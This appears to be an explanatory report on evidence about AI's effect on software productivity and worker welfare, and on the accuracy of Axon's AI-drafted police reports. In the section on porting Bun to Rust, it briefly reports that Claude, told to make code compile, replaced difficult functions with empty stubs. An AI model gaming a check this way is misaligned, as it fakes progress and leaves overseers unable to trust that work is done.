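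The calculation also assumes that the other 70 days of work stay the same, which is doubtful. AI can shorten some of that work by helping to write tests and specifications, but extra code can also make review slower. If code review grows from 10 days to 20, the project takes 95 days and output rises by only about 5%.

### Experiments on single tasks

The best-known experiment found that AI slowed programmers down. Between February and June 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks from projects they already knew well. METR randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task. Otherwise, developers might have saved AI for the easy tasks, making the tools look better than they were.

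Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of uncertainty from 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them faster, which is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them. The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time and the new developers 4% less. The uncertainty ranges were 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out AI having no effect.

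METR doesn't trust these figures much either. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

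The trial therefore missed some of the tasks on which AI saves the most time, and METR thinks its estimates of the speedup are probably too low. Task times were also hard to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. AI was probably speeding up these developers by early 2026, but the trial can't show by how much.

Workers report much larger gains in surveys. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording, when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become.

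The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one. People may also exaggerate. Seven respondents reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more measures of value. METR was able to review public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change.

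METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 result. In a separate analysis of seven of its technical staff, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Code cut the time for the tasks they gave it by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats this as a rough upper limit on the real gain, since it leaves out all the work that people did without the agent.

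### One company's developers over two years

A task experiment can't show how much a developer gets done in a month or whether the gain lasts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a goal of doubling merged changes per engineer within a year. The paper doesn't name the company, but the date, goal and measure match Intercom's, so the study may be an outside check on Intercom's case rather than a second example of success.

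Developers submitted an average of 21.2 code changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, adjusting for changes among their colleagues over the same months. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12%. The gain grew as developers used the tools more, reaching 46% by April 2026 in the researchers' main estimate. Little changed at the date of the mandate.

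The size of the gain is uncertain. Two methods that compare AI users only with colleagues who hadn't yet started using it estimate the average gain at about 14% and 18%, but neither estimate was statistically significant. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that builds over time, which is plausible. But the doubt about Amazon's usage figures applies here too, because energetic developers may simply use more AI.

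Developers don't seem to have reached the goal by splitting their work into smaller changes. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. However, the study couldn't measure how useful the extra code was. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and the cost of AI tools per code change rose more than tenfold.

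### Do whole companies finish more?

The broadest evidence on companies comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton. The paper analyses about 300 million work events, including code changes, completed tasks and calendar meetings, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams.

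The economists estimated AI's effect by comparing firms that adopted it at different times. Suppose one firm gives its engineers a coding agent in January and another waits a year. Over the next six months, code changes rise from 100 to 130 a week at the first firm and from 100 to 110 at the second. The second firm's increase shows roughly what would have happened at the first without the agent, so the estimated effect is 20 changes a week. Economists call this method staggered difference-in-differences.

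The method works only if the firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because the date of adoption depends largely on how long security checks, legal approval and small trials take. That is reasonable, but a firm might also buy coding agents just as it reorganises its teams or starts an ambitious project, and the estimated effect of AI would then include some of the effects of those changes.

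The table gives the estimated changes after firms adopted each kind of tool.

| Measure | Coding assistants | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | Up 12%, but could be chance | Up 30% |
| Commits (saved sets of edits) | Up 9% | Up 20% |
| Code changes submitted for review | Up 5%, but could be chance | Up 23% |
| Tasks and projects completed | Small rise, but could be chance | Small rise, but could be chance |

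The economists measured completed work with records from Jira, a program in which teams track their tasks. A team closes a task once its code is in the live product, and closes an epic, a larger item, when a whole feature or project is finished. For agents, the results rule out a rise in completed work of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time. This makes it less likely that teams were completing bigger tasks, which a count of tasks would not show.

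Employment didn't clearly change either. The data rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff after firms adopted agents, but engineering jobs could have fallen by as much as 13.8%.

The study is consistent with AI either having no effect on a company's output or raising it modestly. If engineers wrote code 30% faster and coding took 30% of a project's time, output would rise by about 7% according to the earlier formula. That is well inside the range that Chen and Stratton couldn't rule out.

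The study may also understate what agents can do now. It counts a firm as an adopter even if only some of its engineers use the tool, so the result averages heavy users with engineers who never use it. Many of the firms had used agents for only a short time when the data ended in March 2026, while developers in the study by He and colleagues took about nine months to double their output. AI models have improved since then.

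Jellyfish, describing an earlier version of the research, suggested that companies may be using AI mostly for low-risk maintenance, and that engineers may spend the time they save on testing or fixing old code. This work could be useful without adding features. Jellyfish sells tools that show where engineering work is delayed, so it benefits if companies believe that coding speed is not their main problem.

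### From code to released software

Individual developers show a similar pattern. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seemed to be working without AI in the week of adoption might have been using it privately.

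Developers who had adopted every generation of AI tool, from code completion to autonomous agents, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and their releases by 30%.

The gap between commits and releases is slightly misleading. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents because those agents can't release software themselves. Without the agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

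Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of development combines the output of the previous stage with human work. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other, is 0.25. This is low, so a large supply of code is a poor substitute for the people who have to turn it into a product.

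Suppose that code and human work matter equally at one stage. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where C is the amount of code and H the amount of human work, each relative to its starting level. If C doubles and H stays at 1, output rises by 21%. If C grows without limit, output rises by only 26%, so code beyond the first doubling adds very little unless people can also handle more of it.

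In open-source projects, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found large early gains only where an agent was the first visible AI tool. Projects whose developers already had AI in their code editors gained little, or only briefly. This seems to conflict with the steady increase that Demirer and colleagues found with each generation of tools. One possible explanation is that the first study measured projects, while Demirer and colleagues measured people, who could be spreading their extra work over more projects.

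More releases also don't guarantee more use. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps had become more common in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but use of new apps in the first three months after launch hadn't increased. The apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to find them. This finding is a weak guide to Axon, because its salespeople already know its customers, who don't have to discover the company in an app store.

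### Why work piles up at code review

Agents also created a queue at code review in companies other than Block. The firms that Chen and Stratton studied took longer to review code after adopting agents. Reviewers also wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. So the delays were probably partly due to the quality of the code, not just the amount.

He and colleagues studied a company that kept producing more code despite the review queue. Code changes rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than comparable changes by the same developers.

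The company coped mainly by shifting review to AI. The share of changes that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a colleague commented also fell, from 39% to 21%, and many other human reviews were approvals without comment.

Whether this was a mistake depends on how good the AI reviewers are. The share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that measure doesn't capture faults that take months to appear, or code that works now but is hard to change later. So the study doesn't show whether the company was removing unnecessary checks or letting problems build up.

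The review bottleneck is therefore less fixed than the averages suggest. A company can get past it by trusting AI to do more of the reviewing, which will become more reasonable as models improve. The extra speed then depends on how much risk the company accepts as well as on the tools.

### How one engineer moved Bun to a new language in 11 days

Some individual projects have gone far faster than any of these averages. Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days under Sumner's supervision. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

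Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should look in Rust, then tried the method on three files before attempting all 1,448. At the busiest times, about 64 copies of Claude were working at once. One copy would write a piece of code, and at least two others would look for faults in it. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

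The first complete version didn't work at all. Fixing one structural problem revealed about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. When told to make the code compile, Claude replaced difficult functions with empty ones, so Sumner changed the instructions. The agents then kept working on the new version until it passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks on some systems. The AI use would have cost around $165,000 at list prices.

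The project was unusually well suited to AI. The old program defined what the new one should do, and the agents could use the tests to find their mistakes quickly. Nobody had to interview customers or settle design disagreements. AI also did most of the code review, although Sumner read a lot of the code himself. In the earlier formula's terms, coding made up nearly all of the work, so a huge increase in coding speed shortened almost the whole project.

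Even here, releasing the code took longer than writing it. Sumner accepted the new code into the main project on 14 May, but on 8 July it was still publicly available only as a preview. In between, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review. The port introduced 19 known regressions, where something that used to work no longer did, and the team fixed them all. The porting took 11 days, about a sixth of the time between the start of the work and Sumner's article.

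People were already using the unreleased version by then, because Anthropic had included it in Claude Code from 17 June. Willison (2026), a software developer, found signs of it in his own copy. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who was using one of its unreleased models, so he had good reason to present the project favourably. Still, the code is public, and the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

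Sumner wrote that the team would never have done the port by hand, and that the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time. AI therefore made a project worthwhile that the team would otherwise have skipped, so the comparison with three engineers working for a year doesn't mean that Anthropic saved three years of salaries. METR tried to capture this difference between speed and value in its survey.

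A firm in Chen and Stratton's data could complete a port like this and still show almost no increase in finished work, because the port might count as a single epic. Most of the firm's other tasks would involve vague requests, old code with few tests, and waiting for colleagues. The port and the modest average gain are both believable because they reflect different kinds of work.

### Has AI doubled the pace of research at Anthropic?

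The newest evidence on a whole organisation comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, an AI company. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The previous pace covers March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

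The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Even so, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is a reason not to treat the small gains in Chen and Stratton's data as permanent. But Anthropic's staff are among the most experienced users of AI, and METR measured how well models perform on tests, not how many finished products reach customers. Axon also makes cameras and weapons, which involves a good deal of work that Anthropic doesn't do.

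### What carries over to Axon?

These studies apply best to Axon's software for storing evidence, writing reports and handling emergency calls. Even there, the benefit probably depends on the age of the code. He and colleagues found that AI raised developers' output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. The oldest code at the company they studied dated from 2012, the year Axon began selling software in earnest. So Axon's newer AI products may benefit more than the older parts of Evidence.com.

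Smith's claim that teams had delivered "multiples" of their roadmaps goes far beyond what Chen and Stratton found for whole firms. Individual teams could have done this, particularly if they were building something new with few dependencies, but it would be very surprising if all 2,200 research and development staff had.

Hardware is harder to speed up. Suppose a new body camera needs eight months of hardware design, prototypes and physical tests, while another team spends six months writing its software. If AI cuts the software work to three months, the camera still takes eight. Amdahl's law overestimates the gain here because it assumes that the stages follow one another, so that time saved on any stage shortens the whole project, but when stages run at the same time, the slowest one determines the release date.

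If the software took ten months instead, AI could bring the release forward by up to two months, at which point the hardware would be the limit. To predict how much its AI mandate would speed up releases, Axon would need to know which work is holding up each product.

A coding agent can't shorten a test of how long a battery lasts, whether a camera survives repeated drops or whether a Taser cartridge fires reliably. Products with radios need regulatory approval before sale, and a drone has to comply with aviation rules. Manufacturing adds further delays while suppliers deliver parts and a factory sets up its production line. If a test reveals a fault in the physical design, the company may have to repeat some of these steps.

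AI could still help hardware engineers analyse test results or simulate a part before making it. Avoiding one round of prototypes could save more time than writing the camera's software twice as fast. The 2026 studies of programmers don't measure this, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply outside software.

Faster development probably helps Axon most with software updates for cameras that officers already wear, because these updates need no new manufacturing. But a police department may have to train its officers, change its policies or get city approval before it uses a new feature. For example, the Los Angeles City Council decided to delay its trial of license plate readers, and faster coding would not have prevented that.

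The mandate could still pay for itself, even if police departments never noticed Axon's products arriving any sooner. Suppose half of Axon's research and development staff (1,100 people) and half of its research and development spending go on software, and that AI allows those staff to finish 7% more work. At Axon's current costs, the extra work would be worth about $7 million a quarter. If those staff each used $856 worth of AI a month, like the developers that He and colleagues studied, the AI would cost about $2.8 million a quarter.

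## How do AI mandates affect employees?

The effects of Axon's mandate on its staff are unknown. Research elsewhere mostly covers people who chose to use AI, or who used it for an hour in an experiment, so it is an imperfect guide to the effects of compulsory use. This research suggests that AI relieves people of some dull work but other work tends to take its place. People who leave a whole task to AI also tend to learn less from the task.

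### What happens to the time AI saves?

An engineer who finishes a task early can rest, do the next one more carefully or take on more work. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months watching how people at a 200-person American technology company used generative AI. Ye also held more than 40 interviews and described the results to Counts, of Berkeley's Haas business school.

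Ye and co-author Aruna Ranganathan found that AI didn't free up time. Employees took on tasks that used to belong to colleagues, or that nobody would have attempted before. They sent prompts at lunch or in the evening, and kept AI processes running while they reviewed code or sat in meetings. They often did this without being told to. They enjoyed the momentum while working, but looking back on their work as a whole, some felt busier and less able to switch off.

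This was one company with no comparison group, and a firm can get busier for many reasons. Ye's explanation is that when people do more, their employer comes to expect it, and they then have to do more again to stand out. A formal output target could speed up that cycle.

He et al. measured working time at the company that aimed to double code changes per engineer. They used the times when developers saved code, submitted changes or wrote reviews.

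| Activity per developer | January–April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Active days a month | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Active weekend days a month | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Share of activity far outside usual hours | 7% | 11% |
| Hours from first to last activity in a day | 4.7 | 5.6 |

The extra weekend work comes to about one day every three months, a modest increase for a team that doubled its output. The real increase is probably smaller, because every additional code change leaves another timestamp. But the records can't show how tiring the days were, and the researchers didn't measure job satisfaction.

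Time saved with AI doesn't always become extra output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) surveyed workers about how much time AI saved them and how their output had changed, and found a correlation of only 0.008 between the two. Rough guesses by workers would hide some of any real link, but many people seem to spend the saved time on something else, which might include rest or better work. An output target would put pressure on employees to use that time to produce more.

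### Less routine work, more checking

In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 68.6% of developers who used AI frequently agreed that their workload was manageable, compared with 55.3% of infrequent users. One developer was glad to stop wasting time on repetitive tasks, and another reported having more time to focus. Frequent users also felt slightly more secure in their jobs. Some of the difference in workload may exist because people with a manageable workload have more time to learn new tools.

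Individual tasks can still be more demanding with AI. *Beyond Productivity* (2026) found that developers reported a higher mental load on everyday tasks when they used AI, even after accounting for task type, task length and individual differences. Under controlled conditions, however, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot had made work feel easier when developers used it in a way that suited the task.

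Both results are plausible if AI takes over the easy parts of a job and leaves people with more judging and checking. A participant in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) said reviewing plausible but faulty AI code "took longer than writing the feature from scratch". Others said their employers had responded to apparent productivity gains by expecting more work in less time.

That pressure can also stop people from learning to use AI well. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025) calls this the "productivity pressure paradox". Developers need to work more slowly while they learn, but higher expectations leave them no time for that, so they fall back on familiar methods. Axon's hackathons might provide some of that time. Relaxing ordinary deadlines, as Yancey's team did at Salesforce, would probably provide more.

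### Do people learn less when AI does the work?

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), the best-known experiment on programmers' skills, found that using AI affects the skills they develop. In the experiment, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could consult a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

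The AI group averaged 50% and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. The median programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it, and Shen and Tamkin think fixing those errors helped people learn.

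Results varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

- Four people left all the coding to AI. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%.
- Seven asked only about concepts and solved their own errors. They took 22 minutes and scored 65%.
- Two had AI write the code and then asked questions until they understood it. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%.

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the stronger programmers may have asked better questions. The experiment also lasted only an hour and used an older chat assistant. Anthropic sells coding tools, though, so it had little commercial reason to publish this result.

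A coding agent leaves the programmer even less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code, while the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent's users built better games in less time, but scored much lower on questions about their own code.

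The students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did only slightly better than the others, and they did worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version. Students still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use.

Other trials have found that AI can help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an AI assistant raised participants' later scores, measured without AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain lasted at least a week. The gain went mainly to people who had asked the assistant for explanations, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access.

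Fan also reviews a trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. A standard chatbot lowered their later exam scores by 17%, but a version that gave hints instead of answers caused no detectable harm. The trial is stronger evidence that how people use AI matters, because the researchers assigned the two versions at random.

An AI mandate can help or harm skills, depending on what it rewards. A target for finished tasks encourages people to delegate everything to AI, which was the fastest approach in Shen and Tamkin's experiment and one of the worst for learning. Experienced engineers working on familiar code lose less by delegating, and some skills will matter less as AI improves. But someone at Axon who has to fix a fault in evidence software that an AI agent wrote will still benefit from knowing how the software works.

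### Compulsory and monitored use

A fair test of a mandate's effect would compare employees who must use AI with similar colleagues who don't have to. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it can't isolate the effect of the mandate. It covers a Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 office, sales and technical staff an internal AI assistant in March 2025. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month.

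The company then required 200 queries a month. Staff who missed the target received a warning, and those who missed it repeatedly faced a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay. By the end of June, 59.1% of staff had tried the assistant at least once, many of them probably because of the mandate.

Much of the use looked like box-ticking. Among the monthly records of people who used the assistant, 12% had exactly 200 queries and only 5% had more than 220. Employees rushed to submit queries at the end of the month. Overall, 31% of queries repeated an earlier one or had nothing to do with work.

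Headquarters halved the target after complaints that it took too much time. Branches made the change at different times, which let the researchers compare staff under the two targets in the same months. The lower target reduced queries by about 29 per person a month, and about 90% of that drop was in repeated or irrelevant queries. Sales rose by 7% among more than 500 sales staff in eight branches.

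Sales staff may have gained time for customers, or used AI more sensibly. Even employees who had tried the assistant voluntarily before the mandate used it less once the target fell, which suggests the company had pushed them to use it more than they found useful. Gong and colleagues didn't measure stress or satisfaction. The company also introduced its first target everywhere at once, so nobody can say what would have happened to those 5,000 people if AI had stayed optional.

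*From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a review, concludes that the same AI system can help workers who feel in control of decisions and burden those who don't. Most of the evidence comes from factories and laboratories, so the finding may not apply well to software engineers. If it does, a mandate that lets engineers decide which tasks suit AI should burden them less than a daily quota.

Monitoring can bother people even when AI use is voluntary. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment with 449 workers, about 30% of those asked did not want their feedback to include how much they had relied on AI. Under a mandate, workers may instead worry that a low figure would make them look uncooperative.

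The harm from stricter monitoring is clearer. *AI and jobs* (2025) reviews research on algorithmic management, in which software does some of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks. It cites an international survey in which 23% of respondents reported harm to job satisfaction and 29% reported discomfort with monitoring. Counting the AI tokens an engineer uses is much less intrusive than letting software assign the work, so these figures probably overstate the effect of ordinary usage logging.

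### Do targets lead to job cuts?

In an account published by the American news company Axios, its chief technology officer, Dan Cox, said his product and technology team had shrunk from 63 people to 43 about six months earlier, in anticipation of what AI would soon be able to do. In January 2026 the team doubled its output, and Cox expected it to double again the next month.

Cox didn't say what he was counting or which period he was comparing. If he was comparing January with the output of the original 63 people, each remaining person was producing almost three times as much. His most striking example was an engineer who used a team of agents to do in 37 minutes what had taken three weeks a year earlier. The engineer had already built something similar, which must have helped.

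Axios cut the jobs in anticipation of these gains. Its chief executive, Jim VandeHei, said that the team had already shrunk from 90 people over roughly the previous two years, and that AI was helping to cut costs in local news so that Axios could hire more journalists. Neither executive mentioned an AI mandate or a productivity target, so the case shows that expectations about AI can lead to job cuts, but not that targets do.

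Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. When the social media company Snap laid off about 1,000 people in April 2026, its chief executive mainly cited AI. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology points out that an activist investor had been demanding lower costs and that Snap had lost money every full year since 2017.

The company that He and colleagues studied seems to have grown while it pursued its target. Total code changes roughly tripled while changes per active developer doubled, so the number of people submitting code must have risen by nearly half. Some of them may have been existing managers who had returned to programming, but there is no sign in the figures that the team shrank.

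A mandate can also reduce hiring without layoffs if managers have to rule out AI before they ask for more people, as at Shopify and Duolingo. This would hurt people looking for their first job most. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses, but employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed work. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

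*AI and Coder Employment*, a Federal Reserve working paper, reports that programming jobs are still increasing overall, though much more slowly than before 2022. Chen and Stratton's results for engineering jobs were inconclusive. None of this research separates employers that mandate AI from those that make it optional. If mandates do lead companies to hire fewer beginners, those companies may later struggle to find experienced engineers who can check AI's work.

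### What can an employer legally require?

In the United States, a private employer can usually require staff to use AI and dismiss those who refuse. Most employment there is "at will", meaning either side can end it at any time for any reason that isn't illegal. Most well-paid software engineers are also exempt from overtime rules, so the law doesn't require employers to pay them extra for longer hours.

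An employment contract or union agreement may restrict what an employer can change when it imposes an AI mandate. Disability law may require an alternative for some employees, such as a blind engineer whose screen reader doesn't work with the approved tool. Federal labour law protects most private-sector employees who join together to object to their working conditions, even if they have no union.

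In other countries, employers may have to consult staff about an AI mandate, particularly if they log AI use. In Germany, works councils, which employees elect to represent them, have a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom also requires employers to have a lawful basis for collecting usage records about individuals and to tell staff what they collect. Axon's obligations would depend on where its developers work, whether they have elected representatives, and whether its records identify individuals.

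## How accurate and useful are Axon's AI-written police reports?

Independent research has found that Draft One saves officers no time, and gives some reason to think it makes reports less accurate. Most of that research tested the product as it was in 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since. The technology appeals to police because it promises fuller and more accurate reports for less work, as the law professor Ferguson (2026) explains in *AI-Written Police Reports Raise Concerns*. Hundreds of American police departments now use Draft One, according to the criminologists Fradella and White (2026) in *AI is writing police reports*.

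### From recording to signed report

Axon's engineers described their system in a short paper, Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*. It doesn't use the name Draft One, but the steps match the way police describe the product:

1. A body camera records the incident, and the footage goes to Axon's evidence storage service.
2. The officer asks for a draft and enters the type of incident and the severity of any charge. The language model ignores these details, so that a word like "felony" can't influence what it writes.
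3. Speech recognition software turns the audio into a transcript.
4. A language model turns the transcript into a narrative, following Axon's instructions on quality and safety. In 2024 this was OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Futurism.
5. Where the model needs information that the transcript lacks, it leaves a gap marked INSERT. The officer has to edit every gap before going on.
6. The officer corrects the rest of the draft and signs it with their full name.

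A Texas sheriff's office said the draft is ready within about five minutes, according to 404 Media's *Texas police used AI to write report about using Flock*.

Officers have to fill in the gaps in the draft, but they can do so without checking the sentences in between. An officer could type the colour of a suspect's jacket into one gap and miss a mistake on the next line.

### How "drop the gun" can become a gun

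Draft One uses the transcript of a recording, not the video. If an officer in a dark car park sees something in a man's hand and shouts "drop the gun", and the man drops a phone, the transcript will contain the command but nothing about the phone. Written accounts of such commands usually involve a gun, so the model may write that the man dropped a gun when ordered to.

An accurate draft would record only the command and leave a blank for what the man was holding. But the model inserts a blank only if it detects missing information, and here the story already seems complete. Ferguson's law review article, *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, discusses this kind of problem as "factual gap-filling".

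The officer in the car park would probably notice the mistake, but smaller ones are easier to miss. *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), from the blog SmarterArticles, gives the example of a suspect who reached "toward" his waistband and a report that said he reached "into" it, which sounds much more like going for a weapon.

Errors can also start in the transcript, and the language model may then build on them, as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) pointed out. In a small test on 20 transcripts, *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) found that the speech recognition program Whisper did well on routine traffic stops but repeated phrases or missed important details in chaotic scenes, which are often the ones in which police use force. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that when people talk over each other, the software may assign one person's words to another. If a bystander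 says "I hit him" and the transcript gives the line to the suspect, the draft may falsely report that the suspect confessed.

Letting the model use the video should help, but it wouldn't fix every error yet. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested four systems, none of them Axon's, on 27 British body camera recordings. The system that did best overall attributed 27.7% of the lines of speech to the wrong speaker, and 13.6% of the events it described had no support in the recording. The clips came mostly from news outlets and included many severe incidents, so error rates on ordinary police work may be lower.

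Draft One has made at least one serious error that contradicted the recording. In October 2026 Australia's ABC News reported on a draft which stated that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. On the footage, the woman had told police that there had been no threats. According to Fradella and White, an officer caught the mistake while testing Draft One on an old incident. It is unclear whether the error came from the transcript or the language model.

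### Does Draft One save time?

Axon has advertised Draft One with a testimonial from the police in Fort Collins, Colorado, who said it cut report-writing time by 82%. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?* reports that Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, distrusted the figure because it came from officers' own estimates. Smith, Axon's chief executive, calculated more cautiously in 2024 that if officers spend half their day on reports and Axon can halve that, it frees a quarter of their time. Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) reports that Axon still claimed on its website in October 2026 that Draft One halves writing time.

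Kulkarni and colleagues give a lower figure. Officers who used the system said it saved 21.93 minutes per report, or 41.81% of the usual time. That implies a normal report takes about 52 minutes, which is believable, but the savings are again self-reported rather than timed.

*No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, only some of whom got access to Draft One. The researchers measured writing time from computer records of when officers started and filed 755 reports. They had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. Adams had expected Draft One to save time, but officers who had it were no faster than the others.

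In RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Adams explained that about half the officers who had used the tool still believed it saved them time. The developers in METR's 2025 trial made a similar mistake about their own speed. A police chief who surveys staff after a pilot could therefore get enthusiastic answers even if the tool freed no extra hours for patrol.

One likely explanation is that officers spend less time typing but more time reading, because they have to compare text they didn't write with their memory or the footage. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. Their deputy chief said reviewing the drafts had reduced the time officers saved, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

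The Manchester trial covered one department and an early version of the product. Its timestamps also include interruptions, such as an officer leaving for another call, which could hide a saving of a few minutes. They would be much less likely to hide a halving of writing time, which would have saved officers using Draft One more than 20 minutes on reports that take nearly an hour.

Later studies of other tools are mixed. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, studied software for writing witness statements and reports at Hertfordshire Constabulary in England. Officers took 18.5 minutes longer per incident with the software, according to a summary by Adams that the ACLU published. Adams also cites a 2026 study in which AI tools that write doctors' notes saved about 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments. The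 doctors had volunteered, so they may have been keener than average. Adams concludes that no independent evaluation supports what vendors tell police departments.

Draft One may still make report writing more pleasant. Officers in Manchester found that it made typing easier, though their department also dropped the product, according to Techdirt. A tired officer might reasonably prefer correcting a draft to starting with an empty page, even if both take 50 minutes. But Axon sells Draft One mainly as a way to get officers back on patrol, and it can only do that if it saves them time.

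### Does it improve the reports?

Axon's own comparison is fairly positive. Kulkarni and colleagues gave 113 pairs of reports to 24 experts with backgrounds in equity and inclusion in law enforcement. Each pair had one report written with the system and one written without it, and the experts weren't told which was which. The table shows their average scores.

| Quality | Without the system | With the system |
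|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Overall | 3.93 | 4.06 |

Only the gains in terminology and coherence were statistically significant. The comparison didn't score factual accuracy, so a report that mistook a phone for a gun could still get full marks for coherence. Language models are good at producing coherent prose with the right terms, so the comparison tested Draft One where it was most likely to do well.

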